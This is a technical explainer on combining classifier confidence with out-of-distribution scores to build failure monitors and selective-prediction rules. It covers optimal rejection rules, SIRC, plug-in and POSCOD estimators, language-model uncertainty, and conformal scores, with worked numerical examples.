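This is confidence thresholding, known as Chow's rule in the selective-prediction literature. If wrong labels on familiar inputs carry no penalty, then $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$ and the rule rejects when $g(x)$ exceeds the same fraction. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.25 in both cases. Thresholding one quantity is therefore optimal when only one of the two kinds of mistake matters.

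### Setting a quota instead of a cost

Few users could specify these three costs. They could more easily state a limit on the share of inputs that the system may reject, but the best rule then depends on how many inputs are OOD, because each rejected OOD input counts toward the limit. The share of OOD inputs is usually unknown and can change from week to week.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoid this dependence by limiting only the rejection of familiar inputs. The system must accept at least a share $\text{tpr}_{\min}$ of them. Subject to that quota, it minimises

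$$(1-\alpha)\,R_S + \alpha\,\text{fpr},$$

where $R_S$ is the average loss on accepted familiar inputs, fpr is the share of OOD inputs accepted, and $\alpha$ sets how much the OOD inputs matter. Their Theorem 2 says that, for $\alpha < 1$, an optimal system rejects $x$ when

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,\text{tpr}_{\min}}{1-\alpha}\,g(x)$$

exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, chosen so that the system accepts the required share of familiar inputs. At $\alpha = 1$ the score is $g(x)$ alone. Inputs exactly at the threshold may need a random decision, which rarely matters for continuous data.

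The proof treats the quota as something to fill as cheaply as possible. Accepting $x$ fills $p_I(x)$ of the quota and adds

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\text{tpr}_{\min}}\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + \alpha\,p_O(x)$$

to the total. The cheapest way to fill the quota is to accept the inputs with the lowest cost per unit filled. Dividing by $p_I(x)$ gives that cost, and multiplying by $\text{tpr}_{\min}/(1-\alpha)$, which leaves the order unchanged, gives $s(x)$. The argument works for any classifier, including a poor one, as long as $r$ is that classifier's own risk.

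With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\text{tpr}_{\min} = 0.9$, the weight on $g$ is $0.5 \times 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9$. The table shows the resulting score for three invented inputs, with a threshold of 0.5. For comparison, it includes a rule that rejects when $r > 0.3$ and one that rejects when $g > 1$.

| Input | $r$ | $g$ | $r + 0.9g$ | Combined rule | $r$ alone | $g$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident but unfamiliar | 0.02 | 3 | 2.72 | reject | **accept** | reject |
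| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.54 | reject | reject | **accept** |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.095 | accept | accept | accept |

Changing the threshold on $r$ would not fix the confidence rule. The unfamiliar input has a lower risk than the ordinary one, so any threshold that rejects the unfamiliar input also rejects the ordinary one. A threshold of 0.07 on $g$ would reject the ambiguous input, but it would also reject an input with $r = 0.01$ and $g = 0.1$, whose combined score is only 0.10.

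Franc and colleagues tested how much the combination gains when the estimate of $g$ is unusually good. They used a standard ImageNet classifier and took one minus its softmax confidence as $r$. For $g$, they trained a second classifier to separate features of ImageNet images from features of real OOD images, though a designer would rarely have such OOD images in advance. They measured the area under the curve of total risk against the share of familiar images accepted, where lower is better. On SSB-Hard, whose classes are similar to ImageNet's, the area was 17.5% for softmax confidence, 14.1% for the likelihood ratio and 6.1% for the weighted sum. Across five OOD datasets, the sum's area was 33% to 62% below that of the better single score.

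The likelihood ratio alone did worse than softmax confidence on three of the five, even though it was trained on OOD images. It does not indicate which familiar images the classifier mislabels, and those errors also count towards the risk. Even a very good OOD detector can therefore be a weaker signal than softmax confidence.

### Equal confidence, different risk

Softmax confidence cannot replace $g$, because it can be identical for inputs that need opposite decisions. Narasimhan and colleagues show this for open-set classification, in which the world contains one more class than the training data. If $u(x)$ is the true probability that $x$ belongs to the missing class, a perfectly trained classifier outputs

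$$p_I(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1-u(x)}$$

for each known class $y$. Dividing by $1-u(x)$ makes the known probabilities add up to 1 and removes all trace of the missing class.

In their example, an input fits all nine known classes equally well. The classifier gives each class a probability of 1/9 whether $u$ is 10% or 90%, so confidence thresholding treats both cases alike, while the optimal OOD detector rejects an input only if $u$ is above a threshold. Softmax confidence can even be higher on an unknown class than on the known ones, as it was in a simulation with three known classes and one unknown.

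The nine-class example assumes that wrong labels on familiar inputs cost nothing. A failure monitor should reject both inputs, because a guess among nine equally likely classes is wrong at least eight times in nine. A small change makes the example count against confidence as a failure detector too. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives two photographs the same output, 90% cat and 10% dog:

| | Cat | Dog | Neither | Chance that "cat" is wrong |
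|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 81% | 9% | 10% | 19% |
| Photograph B | 9% | 1% | 90% | 91% |

For both photographs $r = 0.1$, the chance that the animal is a dog given that it is one of the two. If half of all inputs are OOD, $g$ is 0.11 for photograph A and 9 for photograph B. The classifier's output is the same for both photographs, and the likelihood ratio supplies the information that this output has lost.

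### What in-distribution data cannot reveal

Using either rule requires an estimate of $g$, which depends on the OOD distribution. Franc and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that no method can learn the optimal rule from in-distribution examples alone, except in the trivial case where it has only one possible rejection rule to choose from. Learning the rule here means coming as close to it as desired, with high probability, given enough examples, whatever the in-distribution and OOD distributions are. The proof shows that a method that could do this would also solve a version of OOD detection that earlier work had proved unlearnable.

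The fruit problem shows why. Suppose the unfamiliar items have the same range of shapes as apples and pears but differ in colour. They are either all quinces, with colours averaging 2, or all pomegranates, with colours averaging −2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The monitor must accept 90% of apples and pears. For simplicity, only OOD errors count.

If the new fruit will be quinces, the best rule rejects anything at least as yellow as the yellowest 10% of apples and pears. It lets through 24% of quinces but nearly all pomegranates. A monitor that instead sets its cutoffs at the yellowest 5% and the reddest 5% of apples and pears lets through 36% of whichever new fruit arrives, and no rule has a better worst case. More training data on apples and pears does not shrink the 12-point gap between 24% and 36%, because it doesn't show which new fruit will arrive. Distance scores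 make a similar compromise, since they rise equally for unusually yellow and unusually red fruit.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible distribution, but detectors may still work on the distributions that occur in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems of this kind but finds that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. A weaker standard would not help with the quinces and pomegranates as long as both remain possible.

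Solving this problem requires either making an assumption about the OOD inputs or collecting some. Narasimhan's loss-based plug-in estimator and Franc's POSCOD learn $g$ from unlabelled inputs recorded during deployment.

### When the model is right about unfamiliar inputs

The rules so far penalize the system for every OOD input it accepts, including a brightened cat photo that the classifier labels correctly. Guérin and colleagues instead define the perfect monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those the model gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a review of monitors for camera-based aircraft landing, adopts the same target. Many OOD detectors can serve as failure monitors if designers judge them by the model errors they catch.

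Heng and Soh (2025) derive the best score for this target in *Know When to Abstain*. Let $p_w$ be the distribution of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and $p_c$ the distribution of those it gets right, with familiar and shifted inputs pooled in both. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, rejecting inputs when $p_w(x)/p_c(x)$ is high accepts the fewest wrong predictions among all rules that reject the same share of correct ones. By Bayes' rule, this ratio ranks inputs in the same order as $\rho(x)$, the probability that the prediction at $x$ is wrong, so the ideal score is a single number, the true risk $\rho(x)$.

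If softmax confidence equals the chance of being right at every input the system meets, it is optimal and a second score can add nothing. Heng and Soh note that modern networks tend to be poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence does not match how often they are right.

The true risk also shows how much weight unfamiliarity deserves. Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD inputs and $e(x)$ the probability of a wrong label when $x$ comes from the OOD distribution. Then

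$$\rho(x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,r(x) + \pi\,g(x)\,e(x)}{(1-\pi) + \pi\,g(x)}.$$

If an accepted failure costs 1 and a rejection costs $t$, the system should reject when $\rho(x) > t$, which rearranges to

$$r(x) + \frac{\pi\,(e(x)-t)}{1-\pi}\,g(x) > t.$$

For unknown classes, $e = 1$ and the rule has the same form as before. With $\pi = 0.5$ and $t = 0.3$, the weight on $g$ is 0.7. The weight drops to 0.2 if the model gets half of the OOD inputs at $x$ right, and to zero if it fails on 30% of them. If it fails on fewer than 30%, the weight is negative and unfamiliarity counts in favour of accepting.

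Under covariate shift, the relation between input and label stays the same. The risk at $x$ is therefore equal for both distributions, so $e(x) = r(x)$, and the formula for $\rho$ reduces to $r(x)$, which doesn't depend on the likelihood ratio. For instance, the dark red apple has a true risk of 1.8% however rare its colour is. If the true risk were known, a non-conformity score could only cause false alarms here.

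A monitor has only an estimate of that risk, which is learned from familiar data and often wrong on inputs far from that data. Under covariate shift, a distance helps only by indicating where the estimate is unreliable. For unknown classes, even a perfect $r$ leaves out part of the risk. In both cases, confidence and distance are imperfect estimates of $\rho$, so the best way to combine them depends on which kind of shift occurs.

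### The "wrong questions" objection

Li and colleagues reject the approach of detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained on familiar data. They argue that distance scores measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training, while softmax scores measure how unsure the model is about which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, so both can misclassify inputs however good the model is.

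They extend the argument to models that estimate the training density $p_I(x)$ directly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio of its OOD density to its training density, so the training density alone cannot determine it. In their one-dimensional example, the training data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and the OOD data one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the training data flags extreme values in both directions, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags only high values and reaches 0.921.

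The optimal rule supports this part of the objection, because the quantity that Li and colleagues ask for increases with $g$. A distance can be a poor substitute for that quantity. Suppose every OOD item in the fruit problem is a lemon, with measurements scattered around (2, 5) and a standard deviation of 1. The item at (10, 0), which was a cucumber in the earlier example, then has a $g$ of about 0.04, because it is more likely to be an extremely long pear than a lemon. The dark red apple has a $g$ of practically zero, but the distance monitor rejects both items.

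The objection to softmax scores matters less for failure detection, because the optimal rule needs $r$ to catch errors on familiar inputs.

Li and colleagues also tested methods that combine features and logits. Their own baseline, Hybrid-Add, normalises the Mahalanobis and softmax scores and adds them. It beat both single scores for some models on Textures, a set of pattern photographs, but had no clear advantage on two other OOD datasets. ViM, an established method that also uses both features and logits, did not consistently beat the single scores either. Li and colleagues conclude that such methods may help on particular benchmarks but do not solve the underlying problem.

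These tests measured how well each score separates familiar from OOD images. The optimal rule for this task uses $g$ alone, so an accurate estimate of $r$ should help only where it carries information about $g$. Hybrid-Add also weights its two scores equally, whereas the optimal weight depends on the costs. The results are therefore weak evidence against combining scores to detect failures. The combination clearly beat the likelihood ratio alone in the experiment by Franc and colleagues, which also counted mislabelled familiar images.

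Another part of the objection applies to combined scores as well as single ones. If a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gives dogs the same features as cats, no function of those features can separate them. If the three classes are equally common and the monitor may reject 10% of familiar inputs, it can reject at most 30% of cats, even if it rejects no airplanes or trucks, and therefore at most 30% of dogs. Adding a second score computed from the same features doesn't raise that limit.

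Some measured shortfalls come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used near-OOD benchmark included a training class in its OOD set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still presents its findings as reinforcing those of Li and colleagues, because it also measured a gap between ordinary detectors and one with access to OOD data.

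The obvious remedy is to supply OOD examples during training, and Li and colleagues tried two versions of this. One trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outlier images. It improved OOD detection on most of their unknown-class benchmarks but lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%, so a failure monitor would have more failures to catch.

The other version adds an "anything else" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in this class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines. An estimate of $g$ learned from examples has the same limitation. Franc and colleagues trained and tested theirs on images from the same OOD datasets, so their gains show what the optimal rule can achieve when the designer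 knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

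## Merging the two scores into one

In practice, a designer has to replace the two quantities in the optimal rule with scores such as softmax confidence, which lies between 0 and 1, and a distance, whose scale depends on the network. Adding them directly would let the score with the larger spread determine the ranking. Unless stated otherwise, a failure in the image experiments below is a wrong label on a familiar image or any accepted OOD image.

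### Standardising, ranking, adding and multiplying

Standardising a score means subtracting its average over familiar examples and dividing by its standard deviation. Ranking replaces the score with the percentage of familiar examples that score lower. Both methods need a sample of familiar examples but no labels.

Over the training fruit, one minus softmax confidence averages 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.145, and the distance $d_M$ averages about 1.14 with a standard deviation of about 0.61. The table shows three ways to merge the two scores for the five items from the fruit problem.

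| Item | Prediction | Sum of standardised scores | Sum of percentile ranks | Product of raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pear | pear, right | −1.5 | 57 | 0.033 |
| Long apple | pear, wrong | 1.6 | 137 | 0.41 |
| Lemon | pear, wrong | 5.5 | 116 | 0.092 |
| Dark red apple | apple, right | 3.9 | 116 | 0.074 |
| Cucumber | pear, wrong | 11.8 | 100 | 0.000 |

The sum of standardised scores puts the cucumber far ahead because its distance is about 13 standard deviations above average. It also puts the dark red apple, a correct prediction, above the long apple. Ranks prevent one extreme value from dominating, but they don't show how extreme it is. The lemon and the dark red apple are both farther out than practically all training fruit, so they tie. The product puts the cucumber last because its uncertainty is nearly zero, which makes the product small despite the large distance.

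In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) tested the sum of two standardised scores on five combinations of network and dataset. Their confidence score was the energy, $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is high when the logits are large. For the second score, they removed the part of the feature vector that points along the predicted class's weights and measured the angle between the remainder and the average remainder for that class. On average, the sum distinguished OOD images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.806 for energy and 0.813 for the angle. Using whichever score rated the image as more familiar gave 0.827, and a smoothed version of using whichever rated it as less familiar gave 0.838.

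Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores make approximately independent mistakes because they use perpendicular parts of the feature vector. But perpendicular parts can still carry related information, and the scores had correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 in the two settings the team examined. A low correlation also doesn't prove that the scores are useful. In a rival method that adds two distances, the correlation was −0.06 in one setting because one distance did no better than chance.

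The sum did not always help. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the sum detected images from the similar CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.774, below the 0.792 of energy alone. These tests measured only OOD detection, so they don't show whether the sum is better at detecting misclassified images of familiar kinds. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) did count such errors, and found that pairing softmax confidence with either nearest-neighbour distance or ViM beat every individual score it tested on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

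Ranks allow other kinds of merging. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) compares four merging methods that need only familiar data. One is a majority vote in which each detector's threshold is set at the same percentile and ties count as out-of-distribution (OOD). With two detectors, the vote therefore flags an input if either detector does, which is equivalent to ranking inputs by the higher of their two percentiles.

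Another of the four uses the share of calibration examples that score no higher than the new input on both scores. This share can't exceed the smaller of the input's two percentiles, so it is at most 16% for the lemon and practically zero for the cucumber, even though their distances are extreme. The method suits failures that raise both scores but misses those that raise only one.

*Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) takes a minimum instead. Its classifier gives each input a probability $p_{\text{OOD}}$ of belonging to no known class, and the merged score, where higher means safer, is

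$$\min\{\,1-p_{\text{OOD}},\ \max_k p_k+\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is needed because $1-p_{\text{OOD}}$ equals the sum of the known classes' probabilities. Without $\varepsilon$, the largest single probability would always be the smaller term, and the OOD probability would never determine the score directly.

A designer with labelled outcomes can learn the weights, for example with a logistic regression that predicts failure from the two scores. Like DEUP's error predictor, the regression needs labelled examples of the kinds of failure that will occur in use. Without them, nothing in the training data would lead it to give distance the large weight needed in the lemon example.

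### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, wanted a second score that would affect the ranking only when an input looked abnormal. Softmax confidence is good at separating right from wrong predictions on familiar images, and they did not want to lose that. Their method, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), computes

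$$C = -(S_{\max}-s_1)\big(1+e^{-b(s_2-a)}\big).$$

A higher value of this formula means a safer prediction. The term $s_1$ is the softmax confidence, $S_{\max}=1$ is its largest possible value, and $s_2$ is a second score that tends to be lower on OOD inputs. The constants $a=\mu-3\sigma$ and $b=1/\sigma$ are set using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $s_2$ on familiar data, which requires no OOD examples or labels.

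For a typical input, $s_2=\mu$ and $b(s_2-a)=3$, so the second factor is $1+e^{-3}=1.05$. If its confidence is 0.6, then $C=-0.4\times1.05=-0.42$. A second input has a confidence of 0.95, but its second score is six standard deviations below the mean. Its $b(s_2-a)$ is $-3$, so the factor is $1+e^{3}=21.1$ and $C=-0.05\times21.1=-1.05$. SIRC therefore rejects the second input before the typical one, whereas confidence alone would reject the typical one before the second.

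The formula is easier to read with the sign reversed. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which an input's non-conformity exceeds the average, then

$$\text{suspicion} = (1-\text{confidence})\,(1+e^{z-3}).$$

Merging the scores raises the uncertainty of an input with average non-conformity by 5%. The uncertainty doubles when non-conformity is three standard deviations above average, and grows exponentially beyond that.

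The multiplication is the weak point because the first factor approaches zero as confidence approaches 1, and so does the product. With a confidence of 0.999 and the same abnormal second score, $C$ is −0.021, about the same as for a typical input with a confidence of 0.98. The second score would have to be about nine standard deviations from its mean, instead of six, to rank this input below the typical one with a confidence of 0.6. At a confidence of exactly 1, the second score cannot lower the ranking. A confidence of exactly 1 does occur in practice, because single-precision arithmetic rounds values within about 0.00000003 of 1 up to 1.

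With $d_M$ as the non-conformity score, SIRC gives the lemon a suspicion of about 0.6, the long apple 0.47, the dark red apple 0.14 and the ordinary pear 0.05. These four are in the right order, with both failures above both successes. But the cucumber gets 0.00004, the lowest of all, even though its distance is by far the largest.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged the results over five trained ResNet-50 networks. For the second score, they tried the $L_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the features, and Residual, which measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. Neither score separated correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images, with AUROCs of about 0.48. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.904, and combining it with either score lowered that by less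 than 0.002.

The gains came from OOD images. Across nine OOD datasets, adding Residual to softmax confidence raised the average AUROC for separating OOD images from correct predictions from 0.910 to 0.926. Much of this increase came from a few datasets. The AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.982 on images of random noise, but fell from 0.856 to 0.855 on classes similar to the training classes.

A bad second score did little harm to SIRC. On frames from colonoscopy videos, Residual alone had an AUROC of 0.381, worse than chance, because it gave the frames more normal scores than the familiar images. The combined score still reached 0.955, against 0.958 for softmax confidence. ViM, which adds a residual term to energy, was affected much more. With a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, it accepted 45% of the colonoscopy frames, compared with 14% for energy alone. In SIRC, a second score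 that indicates a normal input only brings the second factor down towards 1, whereas in a sum it can offset low confidence from the first score.

In *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, a longer version of the work, Xia and Bouganis (2024) found that the second scores did not improve performance consistently across OOD datasets.

### The additive plug-in rule

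Narasimhan and colleagues turn their optimal rule into a practical one by substituting estimates for the unknown quantities. Let $s_1$ be the softmax confidence and let $s_2$ estimate $p_I(x)/p_O(x)$, the inverse of the likelihood ratio. The rule rejects an input when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})(1-s_1)+\frac{c_{\text{out}}}{s_2}>c_{\text{in}}.$$

They call this version black-box because it accepts any two existing scores. Like SIRC, it needs only familiar data, plus the costs.

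The second term doesn't shrink as confidence rises. If $s_2$ is low enough, the rule rejects an input even at a confidence of 1, where the second score would have no effect in SIRC.

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the errors in the two estimates bound the rule's excess loss over the optimal rule, so the rule is close to optimal when both estimates are accurate. In their experiments, however, $s_2$ was the $L_1$ norm or Residual, and neither estimates a likelihood ratio. A norm of 400 does not mean that an input is 400 times as probable under the training distribution as under the out-of-distribution one. The formula's weight, which is optimal for a true ratio, is therefore arbitrary when $s_2$ is a norm.

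The benefit of merging the scores varies with the OOD data. Narasimhan and colleagues measured the area under the curve of cost against the share of inputs rejected, where lower is better. Half of the test images were OOD, and accepting one of these cost three times as much as accepting a wrong label. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested with pictures of house numbers as the OOD images, the area was 0.318 for softmax confidence, 0.270 for SIRC with Residual and 0.204 for the plug-in rule with Residual. With pictures of textures, the same plug-in rule did much worse than softmax confidence, at 0.461 against 0.350.

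On ImageNet, the plug-in rule with Residual had the lowest area of all methods on five of eight OOD datasets and did worse than softmax confidence on the other three. With the $L_1$ norm, the plug-in rule did worse than softmax confidence on all eight. The largest gap was on photographs of celebrities, where its area was 0.337, compared with 0.241 for softmax confidence. SIRC with the same norm was never more than 0.007 worse than softmax confidence. Adding the two scores gives the second one more influence than SIRC does, whether it helps or harms.

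Both methods showed smaller gains when Li and colleagues retested them in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. SIRC lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve by about 2% to 5% on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet neither SIRC nor the plug-in rule improved on softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100, the plug-in rule with the $L_1$ norm was almost indistinguishable from softmax confidence. A likely reason is that the norm is large, which makes its reciprocal too small to change the ranking.

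### Learning the likelihood ratio during deployment

The scores so far came from familiar data, which cannot show what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. Inputs recorded while the system is in use can, and nobody has to label them. Suppose a designer has equally many training inputs and recorded inputs, and a share $\pi$ of the recorded ones is OOD. The likelihood ratio then follows in three steps:

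1. Train a second classifier to tell the recorded inputs from the training inputs.
2. For each input $x$, compute the odds $o(x)$ that it came from the recorded set. If the classifier is accurate, $o(x)=(1-\pi)+\pi\,g(x)$, because the recorded set is a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs.
3. Solve for the likelihood ratio:

$$g(x)=\frac{o(x)-(1-\pi)}{\pi}.$$

If 20% of recorded inputs are OOD and the odds at $x$ are 2 to 1, then $g(x)=(2-0.8)/0.2=6$. An input that could only be familiar has odds of 0.8, which gives $g=0$.

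The share $\pi$ is unknown, and the two groups who use this approach estimate it differently. Narasimhan and colleagues set aside some inputs they assume could not be OOD. They estimate $1-\pi$ as the average odds on these inputs.

Franc and colleagues build the lower limit on the odds into the classifier. An ordinary logistic classifier can output odds arbitrarily close to zero, which is impossible here because the recorded set also contains familiar inputs. Their method, POSCOD, uses a corrected formula,

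$$P(\text{training set}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+|a|+e^{\theta^\top\phi(x)}},$$

where $\phi(x)$ contains the main network's features and a constant. The odds are now $|a|+e^{\theta^\top\phi(x)}$ and can't fall below $|a|$. Training fits $a$ together with the weights $\theta$, and with sets of equal size $1-|a|$ estimates $\pi$. The formula is exact if the familiar and OOD features are normally distributed with the same covariance. The share can be estimated only if the OOD distribution does not itself contain a portion of the familiar one, since the data can't show which of the two supplied that portion.

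POSCOD then adds the estimated ratio to one minus softmax confidence, using the weight from the optimal rule. Franc and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with recorded data that were half OOD. The table shows the area, in percent, under the curve of total risk against the share of familiar images accepted. Lower is better. The third column shows the best result from the leading combinations, either sums or SIRC, that use ordinary OOD scores instead of the learned ratio.

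| OOD dataset | Better of softmax confidence and the best ordinary OOD score | Best combination of softmax confidence with an ordinary OOD score | SIRC with the learned ratio | POSCOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 17.5 | 17.0 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| NINCO | 13.6 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 7.4 |
| iNaturalist | 7.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Textures | 7.0 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| OpenImage-O | 8.9 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 6.5 |

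The choice of formula matters little when combining softmax confidence with an ordinary OOD score. These combinations improved on the better single score by at most 0.6 points. SIRC worked best on SSB-Hard and NINCO, whose images resemble ImageNet's, and a simple sum worked best on the other three datasets. Replacing the ordinary score with a learned likelihood ratio lowered the area by 2.2 to 10.6 points.

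How the scores are combined matters more once the ratio is accurate. With the same learned ratio, SIRC's area was 1.5 to 2.4 times as large as POSCOD's. This is partly due to SIRC's default settings, which place $a$ three standard deviations from the mean, a poor choice for this ratio. In a separate test on SSB-Hard with a ratio learned from clean OOD images, the defaults gave an area of 13.2. Tuning $a$ and $b$ on the test set reduced it to 6.6, close to the 5.9 of a sum tuned in the same way. Tuning on the test set isn't possible in practice, but the result shows that SIRC's shape is flexible enough to come close to the optimal rule.

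POSCOD's recorded data and test data came from the same OOD datasets. In one experiment, Narasimhan and colleagues instead trained a CIFAR-100 monitor on recorded data containing one collection of random images and tested it on five other OOD datasets. On four of the five, the black-box rule with the $L_1$ norm, which had seen no OOD images, did better than the learned ratio. When the recorded and test images came from the same source, the learned ratio gave the best result of all methods on five of seven datasets, although only a tenth of the recorded inputs were OOD. Recorded data therefore help most when unfamiliar inputs keep arriving from the same source, but they don't prepare the monitor for the first inputs of a new kind.

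### Language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an uncertainty score has to summarise many probabilities. The sequence probability multiplies them. Perplexity averages them on a logarithmic scale,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token and $T$ is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a sequence probability of 0.081 and a perplexity of 2.3. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a sequence probability of 0.015 but a perplexity of only 1.1. The sequence probability makes the longer text look worse although it contains no doubtful token, so the choice between the two can change the ranking before any second score comes in.

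The usual second score measures how far the model's hidden states (its internal features for each token) are from those of reference texts. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied summarisation and translation, where a failure is a low-quality output. They averaged the hidden states over each text, computed the Mahalanobis distance to the reference texts, and subtracted the distance to a broad collection of general text. Perplexity became a worse guide to quality as inputs grew less like the training data. They merged perplexity and distance by adding their percentile ranks, which avoids comparing the two directly.

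Summing the two ranks with equal weight is a poor choice when most errors come from ambiguity. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks such as detecting toxic comments, on which annotators often disagree. On these tasks, scores that measure only epistemic uncertainty could do worse than simple confidence. The paper's method, HUQ, ranks familiar-looking texts mainly by aleatoric uncertainty and brings in the epistemic score, which can be a distance, for the rest. Like SIRC, it lets the second score matter only when an input looks unusual. Because HUQ adds the ranks instead of multiplying, a confident prediction on a very unusual text can still rank as suspicious.

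Averaging over a whole text can hide one invented name or date in an otherwise ordinary answer. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a Mahalanobis distance for each token at several layers of the network. A linear regression then combines these distances to predict the quality of the answer. Fitting the regression requires answers whose quality is already known, whereas adding percentile ranks requires only reference texts.

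## Putting uncertainty inside a conformal score

The methods so far combine two scores into one number and compare it with a threshold. Another approach uses uncertainty to adjust the conformal score of each candidate answer, then runs conformal prediction as usual. The output is a set of labels in classification or an interval in regression, and the monitor treats a large set or wide interval as a warning. In this section, a failure is a wrong label in classification or an error above the tolerance in regression.

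### Normalised scores in regression

The usual regression score, $|y-\hat y|$, gives every input an interval of the same width. The normalised score divides the error by $\sigma(x)$, an estimate of how large errors tend to be at that input:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{|y-\hat y(x)|}{\sigma(x)}.$$

Either an ensemble's standard deviation or the output of a second model trained to predict absolute errors can serve as $\sigma$. If the target coverage is 95% and the matching quantile of the calibration scores is 2, the interval is $\hat y(x)\pm 2\sigma(x)$. Its half-width is 1 where $\sigma=0.5$ and 6 where $\sigma=3$. With a half-width tolerance of 2, a monitor could accept the first prediction and flag the second.

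Every half-width is the same multiple of $\sigma$, so the width ranks inputs exactly as $\sigma$ does and has the same AUROC. Calibration only converts $\sigma$ into the units of $y$, which makes it easier to compare with a tolerance.

The coverage guarantee holds even if $\sigma$ is poor, as long as the designer fixes $\sigma$ without using the calibration examples. Dividing each error by the same function of its input then leaves the examples exchangeable.

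The warning value depends on $\sigma$. Suppose prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the easy half of inputs and 3 for the hard half. The table compares three choices of $\sigma$, each calibrated to the same coverage.

| Choice of $\sigma$ | Half-width, easy inputs | Half-width, hard inputs | Overall coverage | AUROC of width for errors above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
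| Correct: 0.5 and 3 | 1 | 6 | 95% | 0.83 |
| The same everywhere | 5 | 5 | 95% | 0.50 |
| Reversed: 3 and 0.5 | 30 | 5 | 95% | 0.17 |

With the reversed $\sigma$, the calibrated quantile rises from 2 to about 10 so that the intervals cover enough of the hard inputs. Coverage is unchanged, but the most accurate predictions now have the widest intervals.

### EPICSCORE

A $\sigma$ learned from past errors can be too small where there were few errors to learn from. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025). Normalised intervals widened where the data were noisy but stayed narrow in stretches with almost no data. Their method, EPICSCORE, models the base score itself and includes the uncertainty of that model:

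1. Train the predictor and choose a base score, such as $s=|y-\hat y|$.
2. Split the calibration set in two. For each example in the first part, record the input and its base score.
3. Fit a Bayesian model that predicts the distribution of the base score at any input. A Bayesian model keeps many candidate distributions, weighted by how well they fit the data. Averaging them gives $F(s\mid x)$, the probability that the score at $x$ is at most $s$.
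4. Replace the base score by $s'(x,y)=F(s(x,y)\mid x)$, which says how extreme the score is compared with what the model expects at that input.
5. Compute $s'$ on the second part of the calibration set and take its quantile $t$ as the threshold.

For the absolute-error score, the interval is $\hat y(x)\pm F^{-1}(t\mid x)$. Epistemic uncertainty enters through the averaging in step 3. Where data are sparse, the candidate distributions should differ, which makes their average more spread out and the interval wider. For example, if the predicted error distribution has mean 1 and is approximated as normal, then at $t=0.95$ the half-width is 1.8 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 4.3 for a standard deviation of 2.

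EPICSCORE keeps the usual coverage guarantee for any Bayesian model. Cabezas and colleagues also prove that coverage at each input approaches the target as the calibration set grows, if the model converges to the true distribution of the scores. Neither result guarantees wide intervals on unfamiliar inputs. If the candidate distributions agree on such an input, as the ensemble did about the lemon, the interval stays narrow.

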